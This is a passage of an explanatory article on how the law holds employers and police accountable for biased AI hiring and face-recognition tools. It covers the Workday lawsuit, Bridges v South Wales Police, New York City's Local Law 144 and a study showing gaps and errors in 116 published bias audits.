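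Title VII requires applicants to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists, so employers don't have to prove that none does, which would be almost impossible. But applicants usually lack the model and records they would need for a thorough search. If they fail to find an alternative, the employer can win even if a better tool exists. An employer that has searched for an alternative can at least document which inputs, labels and pass marks it tried and why it rejected them.

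### Federal retreat and state enforcement

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules (Executive Order 14281). The EEOC then moved to close its pending disparate impact cases by the end of September. In December, the Justice Department repealed its rules against practices with discriminatory effects at organisations that receive its funding. The EEOC's plan to rescind the 1978 guidelines on employee selection would go further.

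None of this changes Title VII, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. Fourteen state attorneys general made this point in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, issued in September 2026. They say that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite a statute, and that they will keep enforcing state and federal civil rights laws. The guidance creates no new obligations, but employers that took the federal order as permission to stop checking their results now have reason to reconsider.

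Some states have also passed laws specifically about AI. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, which took effect in January 2026, require employers to notify people when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibit using it in a discriminatory way (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

Applicants can still sue under Title VII themselves. Without an agency to investigate, however, they have to obtain the evidence through the courts.

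### What the applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* could obtain

Derek Mobley and three other job applicants are suing Workday, which makes personnel software. According to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*, the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers who use its software, and so counts as an employer under the discrimination statutes.

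In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over the data from its own bias tests because attorney-client privilege protected it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday had told her that its lawyers selected the data, that the tests were for legal advice, and that it had not submitted the data to a regulator. Workday had also published a fact sheet saying that it tests for bias, but she held that mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege. A company can therefore tell customers that it tests its tools and keep the results from the people suing it.

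The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' records of applicants, because Workday had no legal right to demand them. Some of those customers had told the applicants to get the records from Workday. She encouraged the parties to resolve the problem together. Workday had to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire. According to lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, whose analysis PYMNTS summarises, it also had to produce the historical data behind its bias audits.

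In the latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin let claims under California law go ahead because the applicants say Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). She also allowed one applicant to argue that the tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave, which would make those signs proxies for disability. But she dismissed an applicant's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the applicants had not asked for permission to add it. At this stage a judge considers whether the allegations would support a legal claim if they were true, so the ruling is not evidence for or against the software.

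The largest part of the case concerns age. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to sue together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard the court applied a low bar. Workday later argued that the age discrimination statute does not protect job applicants from disparate impact at all. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view, while the California court rejected it in 2017.

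More than 15,000 people have joined the age group. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break it up, and also opposed combining the claims about race, sex and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

- There is no evidence that the AI features scored most of the people who joined.
- The applicants' own expert did not analyse age, because the data from Workday and others contained no ages.
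- Applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not.

The second point is damaging if correct, but it also means the data cannot show that the tools treat older applicants fairly. The third point is weaker than it sounds, because if one employer rejects 90 per cent of older applicants and another rejects 98 per cent, applicants will describe rejections at both. A useful comparison would need the rates for older and younger applicants at each employer. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

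### A duty to find out

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires British public bodies, in everything they do, to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, even before anyone proves harm. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered what this duty requires of a police force that uses face recognition.

The force used cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and the software alerted officers when it found a likely match. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, argued among other things that the force had not properly checked the software for bias. A witness from the vendor, NEC, said the company had trained it on roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnic groups, but NEC withheld the details as commercially confidential. Bridges's expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, said he could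 not tell whether the software was biased without those details.

The force did have records of 290 alerts from its trials:

| | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 84 | 82% |

An alert about a woman was more likely to be wrong, but the software wrongly flagged more men. To compare false positive rates, the force needed to know how many men and how many women not on the watchlist had walked past the cameras, since these counts are the denominators. It could not count them because it almost immediately deleted the data on people who did not match, which protected their privacy.

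The court ruled that the force had broken its duty because it had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software was free of unacceptable bias on grounds of race or sex. It did not find that the software was biased. The judges accepted that NEC might have good reasons for secrecy, but said that the force could not pass its duty on to a vendor. They did not say how large a test had to be or how small a gap between groups had to be. A public body can meet the duty and still use a tool with some disparity, since the duty is to investigate and take account of what it finds.

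The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, has since run tests of the kind the force lacked. In 2023 it reported on the software that South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police were using. At a match threshold of 0.6, it found no statistically significant difference in false matches by race or sex. At lower thresholds, the software wrongly matched Black people more often than others. False matches at 0.6 were rare, so the test could have missed a difference there. But the results at lower thresholds gave both forces a practical reason not to reduce theirs.

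In December 2025 the Home Office published the laboratory's tests of a different program, which police use to search a national database of photographs. At one of the lower settings, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match 0.04 per cent of the time for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people (9.9 per cent for Black women). Police were already using the program before these figures were made public, so a duty to investigate does not ensure that anyone investigates in time.

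### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and applied since July 2023, is narrower and requires employers to publish certain statistics. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice.

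The rules in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore decide that its recruiters' judgment carries more weight than the tool's output and that it does not need an audit.

The auditor has to calculate impact ratios and either selection rates or the share of each group that scores above the median. The calculations cover men and women, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The auditor also reports how many of the people the tool assessed are of unknown race or sex. The law does not require figures on age, disability, error rates or how well the tool predicts performance.

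The rules include a worked example, with data that a vendor has collected from several employers. These are some of its rows:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

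Only the last of these ratios is below 0.8, both here and in the full example. If the employers had selected one more Native American woman, the ratio would have been 0.90, so the figure is weak evidence. The rules also let an auditor leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. These 17 women make up 0.7 per cent, so an auditor could omit the only ratio below 0.8.

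Auditors normally use *historical data*, which employers collected while using the tool. They may combine data from different employers and jobs, although this can hide a disparity at one employer or in one job. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, they may use *test data*, which the rules define only as data that is not historical.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking other laws against discrimination. An employer that uses a tool without an audit faces a penalty of up to $500 for the first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

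### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit that employers and vendors had published under the law by early November 2024. The city kept no central list, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching company websites. They found 44 reports, from 31 organisations and 11 auditors, containing 116 audits. Each audit covered one tool and, where the report named the position, one kind of position.

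The researchers found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. More than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry survey, but the law doesn't cover all such software. Since employers judge for themselves whether the law applies, nobody can tell from the missing audits how many have broken it. The researchers could find 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors had replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address.

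Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16 per cent used test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind the rest used. Some of the test data had no connection with how a tool treats people. In one case, the auditor used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. About half of any large group will score above the median of random numbers, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does. In another case, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

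Historical data had different problems. Employers set different pass marks for the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. Gerchick and colleagues also found what they call *silent duplicates*, identical results that appeared more than once without explanation. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to report some of the same results in their audits of tools from the vendor HireVue. Pooling data across employers might explain this, and the law allows it. But a reader who treated the four audits as independent evidence would count some of the same applicants several times.

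The audits revealed disparities, with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of them. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex. Some may reflect very small groups, as in the city's example. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's rate. The others showed no clear pattern.

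Auditors did not always calculate the ratios in the same way. Dividing by the highest rate should never give a ratio above 1, but 54 per cent of audits had at least one ratio above 1. Most of these came from a single auditor, DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining data sometimes led it to use a comparison group that did not have the highest selection rate.

The reports also left out basic facts. In 86 per cent of audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. In 62 per cent, they could not find the job. Without a version number, they could not tell whether a ratio that changed between 2023 and 2024 reflected a new model or new applicants.

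### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Several audits had far more applicants with missing information than with complete information. The law requires auditors to count these applicants but excludes them from the ratios.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits on each group's selection rate. If *x* people are of unknown group, then:

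*selected ÷ (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)*

"Selected" and "applicants" count only people known to belong to the group. The lower limit is the group's selection rate if everyone whose group is unknown belonged to it and the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit is the rate if the tool selected them all instead. The researchers divide each limit by the selection rate of the most selected group, which they hold fixed, to get limits on the impact ratio.

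The city's example includes 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If race is what is missing, the ratio for Black applicants could be very different from the published 0.84:

| Assumption | Black applicants among the 250 | Possible selection rate | Possible impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the 250 out, as the rules do | Not counted | 44% | 0.84 |
| They have the same racial mix as the others | 38 | 40% to 49% | 0.77 to 0.94 |
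| They could all be Black | Up to 250 | 27% to 66% | 0.51 to 1.27 |

Across the published audits, 70 per cent of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8 when the researchers assumed that every applicant whose group was unknown could belong to the group in question. The figure fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest. Both figures include ratios that were published as below 0.8.

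The limits show only that many of the published ratios could not rule out a violation of the four-fifths rule. The 70 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how many tools fail it. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and it is just as unlikely that a tool rejected every one of them. But they also doubt the milder assumption, because people who decline to state their race may differ from those who answer.

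Auditors could narrow the range with information they already have. The tool made a recommendation about everyone it assessed, so an auditor can report how many people of unknown race it selected. Suppose it selected 110 of the 250. The lowest possible rate for Black applicants would then be 170/530, if all of the 140 rejected people and none of the 110 selected people were Black. The highest would be 280/500, if all of the selected people and none of the rejected people were Black. The possible impact ratio would run from 0.62 to 1.08 instead of from 0.51 to 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require this calculation.

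### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of companies.

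According to the Comptroller's report, the department received only two complaints about hiring tools in those two years. This does not show that employers were complying. When the state's auditors tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools did not reach the right place. Applicants may also not know that a tool assessed them, particularly if the employer did not give the notice the law requires.

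The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases. The difference shows that the department's finding was weak evidence of compliance. Both checked whether companies had met their legal duties, such as publishing audits and notifying candidates, so neither count measures how many of the tools were biased.

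DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and DCI expects stricter enforcement. DCI is the auditor that produced the duplicated results, and it would benefit if more employers had to buy audits.

### Records or certificates

The best argument for such laws is that they create records where there were none. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, from Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology, describes the law as making employers account openly for how their tools treat real job seekers. Before July 2023, an applicant in New York had almost no way to find out how often a tool selected people of different races. The 116 audits are incomplete, but researchers could use them to find low ratios, duplicated results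 and invented data.

The Workday case also supports this argument. After the magistrate judge let the company keep its internal tests secret, Maatman and colleagues advised other companies to put lawyers in charge of their bias tests so that those tests would be privileged too. Voluntary testing may make a tool fairer, but the public and the courts may never see the results. A duty to publish at least some figures avoids this problem.

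The argument against the audits is that people treat them as proof of fairness. The law has never required companies to prove that their hiring software is not sexist or racist, but news reports said it would when it took effect. One dashboard, based entirely on test data, marked every result for a tool in green. Another auditor said tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

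The two arguments concern different parts of the same document. An incomplete table of counts can still be useful as long as readers can see what is missing, but a verdict that a tool has passed is misleading if the data cannot support it. The law sets no standard for such verdicts. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing clear rules for them, measuring disparities at the pass marks employers actually use, and keeping every audit in a public archive. Employers could then no longer replace an unflattering audit unnoticed.

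Stronger enforcement would also change which audits people see. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who might sue it. An employer that publishes nothing could face more than half a million dollars in penalties over a full year, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no case of the city taking action. Employers with poor results therefore had a reason not to publish them, and the tools in the published audits may well look fairer than the ones nobody has audited.
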